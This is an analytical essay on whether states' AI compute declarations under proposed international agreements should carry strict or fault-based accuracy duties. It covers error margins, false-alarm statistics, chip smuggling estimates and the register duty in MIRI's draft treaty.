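# Strict or fault-based duties of accuracy in AI compute declarations

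## What states would declare, and what it means to get it wrong

A compute declaration is a state's formal report of its AI chips, the facilities that hold them, or its large training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model). Several proposals for international agreements on AI would make these reports compulsory, so that governments that distrust one another can check that everyone keeps to the agreed limits. A state that joined would owe an accuracy duty, which would require its declaration to be correct (everything in it is true) and complete (nothing required is missing). Some state will eventually file a wrong declaration, so the agreement needs to specify whether an error is a breach in itself or only if someone shows that the state was careless, knew about the error or meant to deceive.

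### Why the proposals count chips

Governments that fear dangerous AI systems would rather regulate what those systems can do, but outsiders cannot reliably check this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes in *Verification of Frontier AI* that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and it considers computing power ("compute") one of the more promising things to verify instead. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, and that amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Engineers can measure compute, and the hardware fills large buildings, so others can find it. Governments can also withhold chips, but they cannot withhold an algorithm once someone has copied it. Chip production depends on very few companies, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

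Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors can account for AI chips without prying into much unrelated activity, because the chips are both specialised and bulky. Training data and algorithms, by contrast, take up almost no space. Electricity leaves a large physical trace, but it also powers everything else in the country.

Drafters can then limit the amount of computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Any such limit is a proxy, and Baker and colleagues concede that it may not fully capture the harmful capabilities that worry policymakers. Similarly, a declaration that miscounts the chips in a warehouse endangers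 nobody by itself. It matters because the uncounted chips might be used for something the agreement forbids.

### Chips, sites and training runs

The basic item is an inventory of how many AI chips a state has, what type they are and who owns them. Because chips differ in speed, it helps to convert the count into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. The conversion does not settle which hardware to include. Baker and colleagues list older AI chips, high-end gaming cards and ordinary processors with AI modules as edge cases, and they calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100s. Two honest officials could therefore inspect the same building and report different totals.

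A state would also declare its facilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both chips and data centres. They would put more weight on the chips, because improvements in distributed training allow many small sites to work as one large one and a covert site may be hard to spot.

When a state declares training runs, it is describing a secret activity. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a declaration of use would include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and code, and records of how hard the hardware was working. Developers would submit these through technology that lets the verifier confirm compliance without seeing the secrets themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter arrangement, in which a developer notifies its government or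 an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the chips verifies the notice before granting access. Because this notice is a forecast, it can be honest when filed and still prove wrong if the run takes more computation than the developer planned.

A state's first declaration is probably its most error-prone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that most existing hardware would come under control through declarations made when a state joins, whereas inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. They cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but its catalogue of large, publicly verifiable data centres covers only 15% of the total. A state should do better because it can compel companies to answer,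 but it would still be reporting on hardware that nobody has fully mapped, much of it privately owned.

### How others check a declaration

A technical secretariat would receive the declarations and check them against other evidence in several ways. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspectors who visit a data centre, read the chips' unique identifiers and match them against the declared inventory. Power consumption gives an estimate of how much hardware a site is running, though coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Customs, sales and financial records can reveal more hardware purchases than the declared sites would need. Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of the computation and comparing the results. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and satellites can help detect undeclared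 facilities and activity. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite surveillance reliably finds facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones.

These checks differ in precision. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can identify one missing chip, while an analyst with a power reading can give only a range. The agreement therefore needs an error margin, the largest difference that a state does not have to explain (European Union guidance accepts 30% in developers' own estimates of training compute). A larger difference is a discrepancy, which the state must explain. If the gap remains after the state has had a chance to explain it, the discrepancy is unexplained. Some discrepancies will be false alarms, where the state has hidden nothing and the difference comes from a meter error, a customs clerk's mistake or a problem with a definition.

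### Correct and complete

Baker and colleagues take the terms "correct" and "complete" from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks states' declarations of nuclear material. If a state reports 40,000 chips at a site that holds 37,000, its declaration is incorrect. If it reports that site accurately but leaves out a university cluster, its declaration is incomplete. A single move can cause both errors. If 3,000 chips move to an unlisted building the week before the count, the old site's entry is too high and the new site is missing, even though the national total is right.

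Completeness is much harder to check than correctness. Inspectors can test correctness by going to a known place and comparing what they find with the entry. To test completeness, they have to rule out both undeclared work on declared machines and machines that nobody has told them about. The distinction also matters for fault, because officials who omit a cluster may never have heard of it, while those who file a false entry at least had the entry in front of them.

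The duty of accuracy is also separate from the duty to obey the agreement's limits. A state that openly declares a prohibited training run has broken the limit but fulfilled its accuracy duty, and any sensible agreement would treat it differently from a state that hid the same kind of run.

### Five standards for one missing batch of chips

An invented case shows how the possible standards differ. A state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents under an agreement with an error margin of 5%. Manufacturers' sales records point to 112,000. The gap is large enough to matter: 12,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform 10^24 operations in under three days. From the most demanding standard for the declaring state to the least, the drafter could choose among these:

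- Strict duty without defence. Inspectors establish that the state really has 112,000 chips, and that is the end of the argument. A cloud company had left 12,000 of them off its return, and the ministry had no reason to doubt the company. The state is in breach anyway.
- Presumed breach. The discrepancy counts as a breach unless the state explains it. If the state produces export papers showing that a broker shipped 12,000 chips abroad before the declaration date, the matter is closed. If it cannot, it is in breach, even though nobody has found the chips.
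- Negligence. The state is in breach if it failed to take reasonable care. Its ministry never compared the companies' returns with their purchase invoices, a routine check that would have exposed the gap. Had the ministry made the comparison and been fooled by good forgeries, there would be no breach.
- Knowledge. Officials had read an internal audit that listed the extra 12,000 chips, and they filed the old figure regardless. Perhaps they only wanted to meet a deadline. Their motive does not matter.
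- Intent to deceive. Officials left the chips out so that inspectors would not find the training run for which they were using them. Under this standard the officials with the deadline would escape.

The two lowest rungs raise a problem for states that does not arise for individuals on trial, because a state has no single mind. The company or the army may know something that the ministry signing the declaration does not, so a drafter who writes "knowingly" has to say whose knowledge counts. Baker and colleagues discuss the related difficulty of telling whether a government stands behind a company's violation, and suggest reporting requirements as a partial answer. A host government can reasonably expect to notice trouble on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report could indicate complicity. That seems a fair inference if the government has a capable regulator,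 but if the regulator has very few staff and only basic tools, a failure to report is better evidence of negligence.

Presumed breach is a slightly odd fit for this list. A state breaches a strict duty if its declaration is inaccurate, whereas a presumption of breach rests on evidence of inaccuracy, which may be wrong. The export papers in the example show that the declaration was right all along, which would clear the state under a strict duty too. A state that says "the company misled us" is conceding that its declaration was wrong and asking to be excused. A presumed-breach clause has to specify whether such excuses count, because that affects how harsh the clause is.

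### Breach, proof and consequence

People who ask for "strict" declaration rules may want rules that allow no excuses, put the burden of explanation on the suspected state, or impose severe penalties. A drafter can decide each of these separately.

Under general international law, a breach requires fault only where the obligation itself does. A treaty that provides only that declarations "shall be correct and complete" therefore most likely creates a strict duty, even if its drafters did not consider the question.

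Who must prove a breach is a question of evidence, separate from whether the duty is strict or fault-based. An agreement could require negligence for a breach but presume it, leaving the state to show that it took care. It could also impose a strict duty and make the accusing side prove the inaccuracy. Baker and colleagues give an example of conduct that an agreement could treat either as evidence of a breach or as a breach itself. If a state refuses to cooperate with inspectors, others might presume that it has violated the underlying rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement might define the refusal as a procedural violation of its own.

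What follows is a further choice, and much of what follows need not wait for a finding of breach at all. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses:

- a request for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts;
- a focused investigation of the suspicious site, company or activity;
- more intrusive checks than the agreement would normally allow;
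- in extreme cases, a demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation;
- a penalty applied in part, or with some probability, to deter a state from assembling one large violation out of many ambiguous ones.

Only the partial penalty looks like punishment, and it is the hardest of the five to justify against a state that may have hidden nothing. The investigation has some of the same effect without any accusation, because it is burdensome and so gives the state a reason to keep its records in order. The shutdown protects the other parties from a violation in progress on declared machines, but it imposes a large economic loss on an innocent state if the discrepancy was a false alarm. So a government that wants a fast response to missing chips may need only the right to investigate, or to demand a pause, on suspicion, rather than a strict definition of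 breach.

### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

No compute declaration treaty exists. Such a treaty would mean little without the United States and China, which are discussing something narrower. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In mid-November VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that an emergency mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of serious incidents was not yet operational. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the coming talks to cover warnings about safety problems and ways of testing advanced systems.

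Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted in late November that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. Nothing announced so far involves counting chips, and Trump continues to reject what he calls "globalist regulation".

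Researchers have gone further than governments, but mostly on detection. Wasil and colleagues expressly leave the response to non-compliance as a separate question for later work, adding only that small-scale chip smuggling would warrant a weaker response than an illegal training run. Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement from their scope. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish the rules of an agreement, the institutions that penalise violations and the technical means of checking, and study only the last. Baker and colleagues list responses but do not discuss what degree of fault would turn a discrepancy into a breach. A drafter can therefore learn a good deal from this literature about how inspectors might find 12,000 missing chips, but very little about what the state should owe once they have. Most of the evidence on what it should owe has to come by analogy from nuclear safeguards, chemical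 weapons declarations, emissions trading and the International Monetary Fund's reporting rules.

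## Setting the error margin

The error margin determines whether 12,000 missing chips require an explanation, so the drafter has to set it before the fault standard can apply. It matters most under a strict duty, where it is the only allowance for honest error. If the margin is too narrow, the technical secretariat will spend its time questioning states that have hidden nothing. If it is too wide, a dishonest state knows how many chips it can hide without having to explain them. A sensible choice starts from the size of the errors that honest states make.

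### Where honest errors come from

Officials can disagree about when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, covers chips that are ready for installation, which may take a while to come online. If a state declares only working chips, its total will fall short of one built from sales records by the number of chips in warehouses, in transit or kept as spares. Only operators' stock records would show how many spares they keep. Failed chips add to the gap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. That is roughly 4,300 failures in 90 days, although many presumably end with a restart rather than a dead chip. An agreement can avoid most of these disputes by requiring states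 to declare every chip on their territory, working or not, until the owner certifies its destruction.

Different cut-off dates can cause larger discrepancies. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents that grew at that rate would add about 21,000 in a week. If its officials count on 30 June and the inspectors count on 7 July, both counts can be exactly right and still differ by 2%. Sales records have a similar problem, because Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters and Epoch AI has to spread the sales evenly to convert them.

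Conversion to H100-equivalents can produce a gap even when everyone agrees on the number of chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, but manufacturers' specifications are not always clear. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a range of 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second for versions of one Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B. The H100's figure is 989 trillion, so 100,000 of the Huawei chips could count as anywhere from 28,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. Peak speed is also only one possible measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A unit based on agent capacity would rank the same hardware differently. States could keep these problems out of their declarations by reporting how many chips of each model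 they have and letting the secretariat convert the counts with one published table.

Differences in scope can cause even larger discrepancies. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips at 200,000, while You and colleagues estimated about 800,000. They suspect that the lower figure covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. If so, both figures could be right, and no reasonable error margin would cover the gap between them.

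Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves, matters for training runs and for any estimate of the hardware behind them. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, so the same chips could do three times as much computation in one month as in another. Estimating the number of chips from power readings involves a similar guess. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, and an analyst who assumes exactly twice at a site where the true ratio is 1.8 will underestimate the number of chips by 10%.

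People also make mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimate of who owns the world's AI chips after finding that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category. The error had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. Epoch AI's staff are specialists with no motive to deceive, and a ministry that adds up returns from hundreds of companies should expect to make some similar errors.

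### Chips the government does not know about

Smuggling produces much larger errors. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the detection rate in the first method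 (anywhere from 10% to 80%) relies on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud, and both methods probably count some of the same chips.

Other estimates fall in the same broad range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called these data patchy and likely unreliable. For all of 2024, it estimated 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because the analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate on the CNAS method.

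Smuggling can make two countries' declarations wrong at once. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court where the other 50,000 went. If they went to China, a host government that relied on import records would declare 50,000 chips too many, and China, if it did not know about them, would declare 50,000 too few. Customs data show a similar gap between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

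I would cover chips that a government doesn't know about with a separate rule, because an error margin wide enough to excuse a government that missed a third of its chips would also excuse one that hid them. The rule could perhaps give states a period in which to add these chips to the inventory as they find them. I also doubt that the chips are so hard to find. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, and American reporters who looked for sellers found dozens, so a government that wanted a better count could start by questioning sellers.

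### The European Commission's 30%

The closest official precedent for a compute margin is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. Developers therefore need to estimate their training compute, and the Commission describes two ways to do it.

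The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

In the formula C = N × L × H × U, C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation. One of the Commission's examples is an image model whose developer used 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that gives about 10^23 FLOP.

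The architecture-based method needs no information about hardware. For many large language models it reduces to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

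The European Commission lets developers use either method, or another, provided that the result is "in the providers' best judgement, accurate within an overall error margin of 30%". Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, for instance when a developer estimates compute before training has finished.

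The words "best judgement" make the Commission's 30% margin less strict than it sounds. A developer who honestly and reasonably expected its estimate to be within 30%, but was off by 40%, seems to have done what the Commission asked. A drafter who copied the 30% figure into a treaty without those words would turn a test of honest estimation into a strict duty with a 30% allowance.

Erben and colleagues give some idea of whether a 30% margin is generous. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Hardware-based and architecture-based estimates usually agree too, but they can differ by a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some inputs. Erben and colleagues recommend combining these two estimates with a harmonic mean. If one method gave 10^25 FLOP and the other 2 × 10^25, the combined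 figure would be 1.33 × 10^25, and the higher estimate would be 50% above it. They call for an allowed margin of error but don't name a number, and they would treat a mismatch between the methods as evidence of non-compliance only if it were implausibly large, such as more than tenfold.

Erben and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about what to count. When a developer uses one model to generate private training data for another, the Commission includes the computation spent on generating the data, even data the developer discards. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude that computation. For a developer who relies heavily on such data, this difference could matter far more than any measurement error.

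### Why 30% would not suit an inventory

A developer estimates the size of a training run mainly to find out whether it exceeds a threshold. Runs differ in size by factors of thousands, so a 30% error changes the answer only for runs close to the threshold. A chip inventory has no threshold, and someone could be using any chip missing from it. For a state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, a 30% margin would leave 300,000 unaccounted for. At 10^15 useful operations per second each, they would take less than an hour to perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a single training run.

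A national total should also be proportionally more accurate than its parts, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a state has 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each, and each site's count is typically off by 1,000, or 10%. If the errors are independent, the national total will typically be off by 10,000 (the error at one site times the square root of the number of sites), or 1%. With errors of 30% at each site, the total would typically be off by 3%. Errors don't cancel when the sites share the same mistake. If all 100 use a conversion rate that is 10% too low, the national figure will be 10% too low too, which is another reason to settle conversion rates in the treaty.

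Percentages have a further drawback when some states have far more compute than others. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States. With a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, a margin of only 2% would let the United States leave nearly 300,000 unexplained. Many other parties would own far fewer than that in total, and they might reasonably object.

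### What a given margin catches

Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents every 90 days, and the secretariat compares each declaration with its own count. If the state is honest, the difference averages zero with a standard deviation of 10,000, so about two-thirds of the differences are within 10,000 of zero. The secretariat asks for an explanation only when its count exceeds the declaration by more than the margin. I assume that the differences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the errors in different reports are independent.

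With a standard deviation of 10,000 chips, a margin of 20,000 is two standard deviations, and an honest state exceeds it by chance in 2.3% of reports. At a margin of 30,000, or three standard deviations, the chance falls to 0.13%. If a state hides 15,000 chips and the secretariat's evidence covers them, as manufacturers' sales records might, the average difference rises from zero to 15,000. A random error of 5,000 in the same direction is then enough to reach the lower margin, and an error of 15,000 is enough to reach the higher one.

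| | Margin of 20,000 | Margin of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm in one report | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| At least one false alarm in a year, one state | 9% | 0.5% |
| At least one false alarm in a year, 20 such states | 84% | 10% |
| 15,000 hidden chips flagged in one report | 31% | 6.7% |
| 15,000 hidden chips flagged at least once in a year | 77% | 24% |

Which margin is better depends on what happens after a flag. With a margin of 20,000, twenty honest states would produce about two false alarms a year in total. That seems tolerable if the secretariat only asks to see some papers, but it is too many if a flagged state is in breach unless it can prove its innocence. If one of the twenty were hiding 15,000 chips, about 58% of the flags in an average year would still fall on the nineteen honest states with the lower margin. With the higher margin, that share would drop to 28%, but the dishonest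 state would probably not be flagged at all that year.

These false-alarm rates are probably too low. Under the bell curve, an honest error of 50,000 chips should occur about once in 3.5 million reports. Epoch AI made a bookkeeping error of the same proportion, 5%, in fewer attempts than that. Real declarations will contain occasional large blunders that a standard deviation calculated from ordinary reports does not predict. Widening the margin to cover them would be a mistake, since a blunder is usually easy to explain once someone finds it.

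The false-alarm rate also doubles if the secretariat queries shortfalls, where it finds fewer chips than the state declared. Shortfalls are worth querying because the missing chips may have gone to an unlisted site. With a margin of 20,000 in both directions, an honest state has a 17% chance of at least one false alarm a year, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of the twenty states will have one.

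Even the lower margin leaves a lot of computing power unaccounted for. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, 20,000 chips perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. That speed assumes 8-bit arithmetic at roughly half of the H100's peak. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the job still takes only about 35 hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, so a developer could assemble a cluster of that size from chips that nobody has to account for under the agreement.

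A narrower margin would not solve this. About 130 chips running at the faster speed for the full 90-day period could reach 10^24 FLOP. If the count has a standard deviation of 10,000 chips, a margin of 130 would flag honest states in nearly half of their reports. Counting chips can limit how much hardware a state hides, but it cannot rule out a single prohibited run, which the parties would have to detect by other means.

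### Errors that keep pointing the same way

An honest state's random errors should fall on both sides of zero. A state that always hides 15,000 chips will nearly always appear to have more than it declared, even though most of its reports stay within the margin. A secretariat that looks at each report separately will miss this pattern.

The secretariat could instead average the four reports in a year. Random errors partly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of only 5,000. If the secretariat asked for an explanation whenever the yearly average exceeded 10,000, an honest state would face a false alarm in 2.3% of years, and a state hiding 15,000 chips would be caught in 84% of years. The single-report margin of 20,000 is worse on both measures, with false alarms in 9% of years and detection in 77%. But averaging is slower, because it needs a year of reports, and a developer can train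 a model in much less time than that.

Innocent errors can be just as persistent as deliberate ones. If the inspectors always count five days after the state does, and the stock is tripling every year, they will find about 15,000 extra chips every time, just as they would if the state were hiding 15,000. With a delay of a full week, an honest state would exceed a margin of 20,000 in more than half of its reports. A run of errors in one direction is therefore good evidence of a systematic problem but poor evidence of its cause. The obvious next step is to count on the same day as the state, which will remove a gap caused by timing but not one caused by hidden chips.

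Outside observers tend to undercount. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese AI systems as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems in an opaque sector. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says its findings on diverted chips almost certainly understate the true volume. If the secretariat depends on evidence like this, an honest state should normally declare more chips than the secretariat can find. A declaration that exactly matches the outside estimate may therefore deserve a second look, because the state could have read the published figures and declared only the chips others already knew about.

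### Who should set the margin

The treaty could fix one margin for everyone, which would be simple, treat states alike and prevent arguments over the margin after a discrepancy appears. But the same number would have to suit both a state with a few new data centres and one with thousands of old servers spread across universities and small firms. It would also have to suit different kinds of evidence. An inspector who reads serial numbers at a known site should need almost no margin, while Epoch AI's estimates from company accounts mostly have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. A fixed margin could also become outdated, because technology will change faster than governments can amend a treaty.

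Alternatively, each state could declare its own margin and explain how it was calculated, much as the European Commission expects developers to document their uncertainties. A state that knows its records of older chips are poor could say so in advance, and the secretariat would learn where to look. But states would have a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. If the state with a true standard deviation of 10,000 claimed 20,000 and received a margin of twice its claim, or 40,000, it could hide 15,000 chips with only a 0.6% chance of a flag in any one report. The secretariat could eventually notice that the state's counts were more consistent than it claimed, but that would take several years of quarterly reports.

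I think it is better for states to propose margins within limits that the treaty sets. The treaty would fix the definitions, the counting date and a maximum margin for each kind of evidence. The maximum would be set both as a percentage and as a number of chips, because a percentage alone would give states with many chips an enormous allowance. Each state would list its sources of error and justify a margin below the maximum. The secretariat would then check these claims against the discrepancies it finds and could narrow a margin that was too generous. The narrower margin should apply only to future declarations, so that a state that stayed within its agreed margin is not later found in breach.

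## Treating every unexplained discrepancy as a breach

Once the treaty has an error margin, the simplest rule is that any discrepancy larger than the margin puts the state in breach unless it shows that its declaration was right. The state that declared 100,000 H100-equivalents against sales records of 112,000 could defend itself with export papers, but not by arguing that a cloud company had lied, because the rule disregards what its officials knew.

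This rule combines a strict duty with a presumption of breach. The two should be judged separately, because the best arguments for the rule support the duty, while the main objection is to the presumption.

### Why a drafter might want it

To prove intent, the accusing side has to show what officials knew when they signed, and the evidence for that is in the ministry's files. A foreign government may have an intercepted message or a defector's account, but using it openly could expose the source. A state that hides chips on purpose will also try to make the omission look like a mistake. Under the strict rule, the secretariat only has to show that the gap between the state's number and its own is larger than the margin.

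A finding of breach can therefore come quickly, but speed matters less because the agreement can allow an inspection or a pause in computing on suspicion alone. The finding mainly matters for later consequences such as sanctions, which can usually wait a few weeks.

A better argument for the strict rule is its effect on record-keeping. Under a negligence rule, a state need only take reasonable care, and a tribunal has to decide what that means for a ministry whose systems it barely knows. Under the strict rule, the state is penalised for its errors however careful it was, so it has a reason to improve its records as long as the improvement costs less than the penalties it avoids. Its own officials, who know the records best, decide which improvements are worth making.

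The strict rule also stops a government from using private companies as cover. If a breach depends on what the government knew, the government gains by not checking its cloud companies' figures. It could even run a secret programme through a nominally private company and accept that company's false return in apparent good faith. Under a strict duty neither tactic avoids a breach, because the state is responsible for its declaration whoever supplied the figures. The state can still fine the company at home, which foreign governments cannot do.

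### What the penalty has to achieve

A penalty deters concealment if hiding the chips costs the state more than it gains. The expected cost for one report is:

expected cost = p × F

Here p is the chance that the state exceeds the margin and F is the penalty. The state in the earlier example has about 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, a margin of 20,000 and random errors with a standard deviation of 10,000. Suppose for now that the penalty is 100, in arbitrary units, and that the state can never explain a gap. If it hides 15,000 chips, it has a 31% chance of exceeding the margin, so its expected penalty is 31 per report. If it hides nothing, its expected penalty from false alarms is still 2.3.

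The state faces that expected penalty of 2.3 even if it is honest, so hiding chips adds only about 29. If the hidden chips are worth 20 to the state in each reporting period, it does better by declaring them. If they are worth 40, the penalty has to rise to 140 to deter hiding them, which also raises an honest state's expected penalty to 3.2. Larger concealments are easier to deter. A state that hides 40,000 chips has a 98% chance of exceeding the margin, so its expected penalty is 98 when the full penalty is 100.

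The rule looks worse when payments are totalled across states. If one of twenty such states hides 15,000 chips all year, it can expect to pay 123 over four reports, while the nineteen honest states pay 173 between them.

Better records would reduce the error that honest states contribute, but the secretariat contributes some too. Suppose the state and the secretariat contribute equally to the variance of the gap (the square of its standard deviation). If the state's own count became perfect, the standard deviation would fall from 10,000 to about 7,100, and the cost of false alarms would fall from 2.3 to 0.23 per report. That is a strong reason to invest in records, but the remaining 0.23 comes from the secretariat's errors, and the state would bear it however good its records were.

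A state could also lower its chance of a false alarm by declaring chips it does not own. If the secretariat queries only chips in excess of the declaration, overstating by 10,000 chips cuts that chance from 2.3% to 0.13%. The state could later buy 10,000 real chips and use them in secret, because its declaration would already include them. Querying shortfalls as well would remove most of the incentive to overstate, but it would double the number of false alarms.

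### Punishing measurement noise

When a discrepancy exceeds the margin by chance, an honest state may have no explanation to give, because its records match its declaration and the error is in the secretariat's estimate. Treating the discrepancy as a breach would punish the state for measurement noise.

Supporters of the strict rule can reply that the margin exists to absorb noise, so the drafter should widen it. A margin of 30,000 almost eliminates the honest state's cost, but it also reduces the expected cost of hiding 15,000 chips from 31 to 6.7. The drafter could then raise the penalty to 460 to restore the deterrent. On paper, this is better than the original rule, because hiding costs as much as before and honesty costs less:

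| Expected cost per report | Margin 20,000, penalty 100 | Margin 30,000, penalty 100 | Margin 30,000, penalty 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hiding 15,000 chips | 31 | 6.7 | 31 |
| Honest state, random errors only | 2.3 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Honest state that also makes one large blunder in 100 reports | 3.3 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

The large blunders in the last row reverse the result. If a ministry forgets a cloud company with 50,000 chips, the error will probably exceed either margin, and under a strict duty an innocent explanation does not excuse it. Because the wider margin carries a higher penalty, the state is penalized more than it would have been under the narrower one. A wide margin with a severe penalty is fair only if honest states hardly ever make large mistakes, which is unlikely in new declarations of privately owned hardware.

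Alternatively, the drafter could drop the presumption and keep the strict duty. A gap above the margin would lead to a physical count, and the state would be in breach only if inspectors found the undeclared chips. Inspectors still wouldn't have to ask why the chips were missing from the declaration. Suppose they find the chips in half of the real cases and wrongly confirm one false alarm in twenty. With the 20,000 margin and a penalty of 100, the expected penalty per report would be 15 for a state hiding 15,000 chips and about 0.1 for an honest state. Compared with the presumption, this halves the deterrent but cuts the honest state's expected penalty by 95%. However, a state that hid its chips well enough to defeat an inspection would escape, and the presumption is mainly meant to catch such states.

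Even with a perfect count, a strict duty has drawbacks. If a forgotten warehouse and a secret training cluster are both breaches, other governments learn little from hearing that a state is in breach. Their diplomats may become reluctant to find any state in breach, and the application of a seemingly automatic rule would then depend on politics. Officials who discover an old error would also have a reason to keep quiet, unless the treaty reduces the penalty for states that correct their own declarations.

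### The register duty in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, have drafted the full text of a possible agreement. Its Article V gives each party 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register must list the chips' location, type and quantity, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". Each party must then provide an "updated and accurate register" at least every 90 days.

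Article V sets no error margin for the register and does not mention negligence, knowledge or intent in connection with its accuracy. Read alone, it seems to make a register with one missing chip a breach, regardless of fault. The surrounding paragraphs support this reading, because the drafters qualified other duties there but left the register duty unqualified. Parties need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside the large clusters, which is a standard of care, and they must not split up or conceal clusters for the purpose of evading the rules.

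Some provisions make it easier to produce an accurate register. Broken chips count as working until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction, and parties must give 14 days' notice of planned transfers. For training runs, the draft requires only an estimate of total FLOP, which leaves more room for honest error.

The consequences of an inaccurate register are much less strict. Article II does not define accuracy, but it requires the parties to presume that AI development is aimed at artificial superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without the technical body's authorisation. An error in the register does not trigger that presumption by itself.

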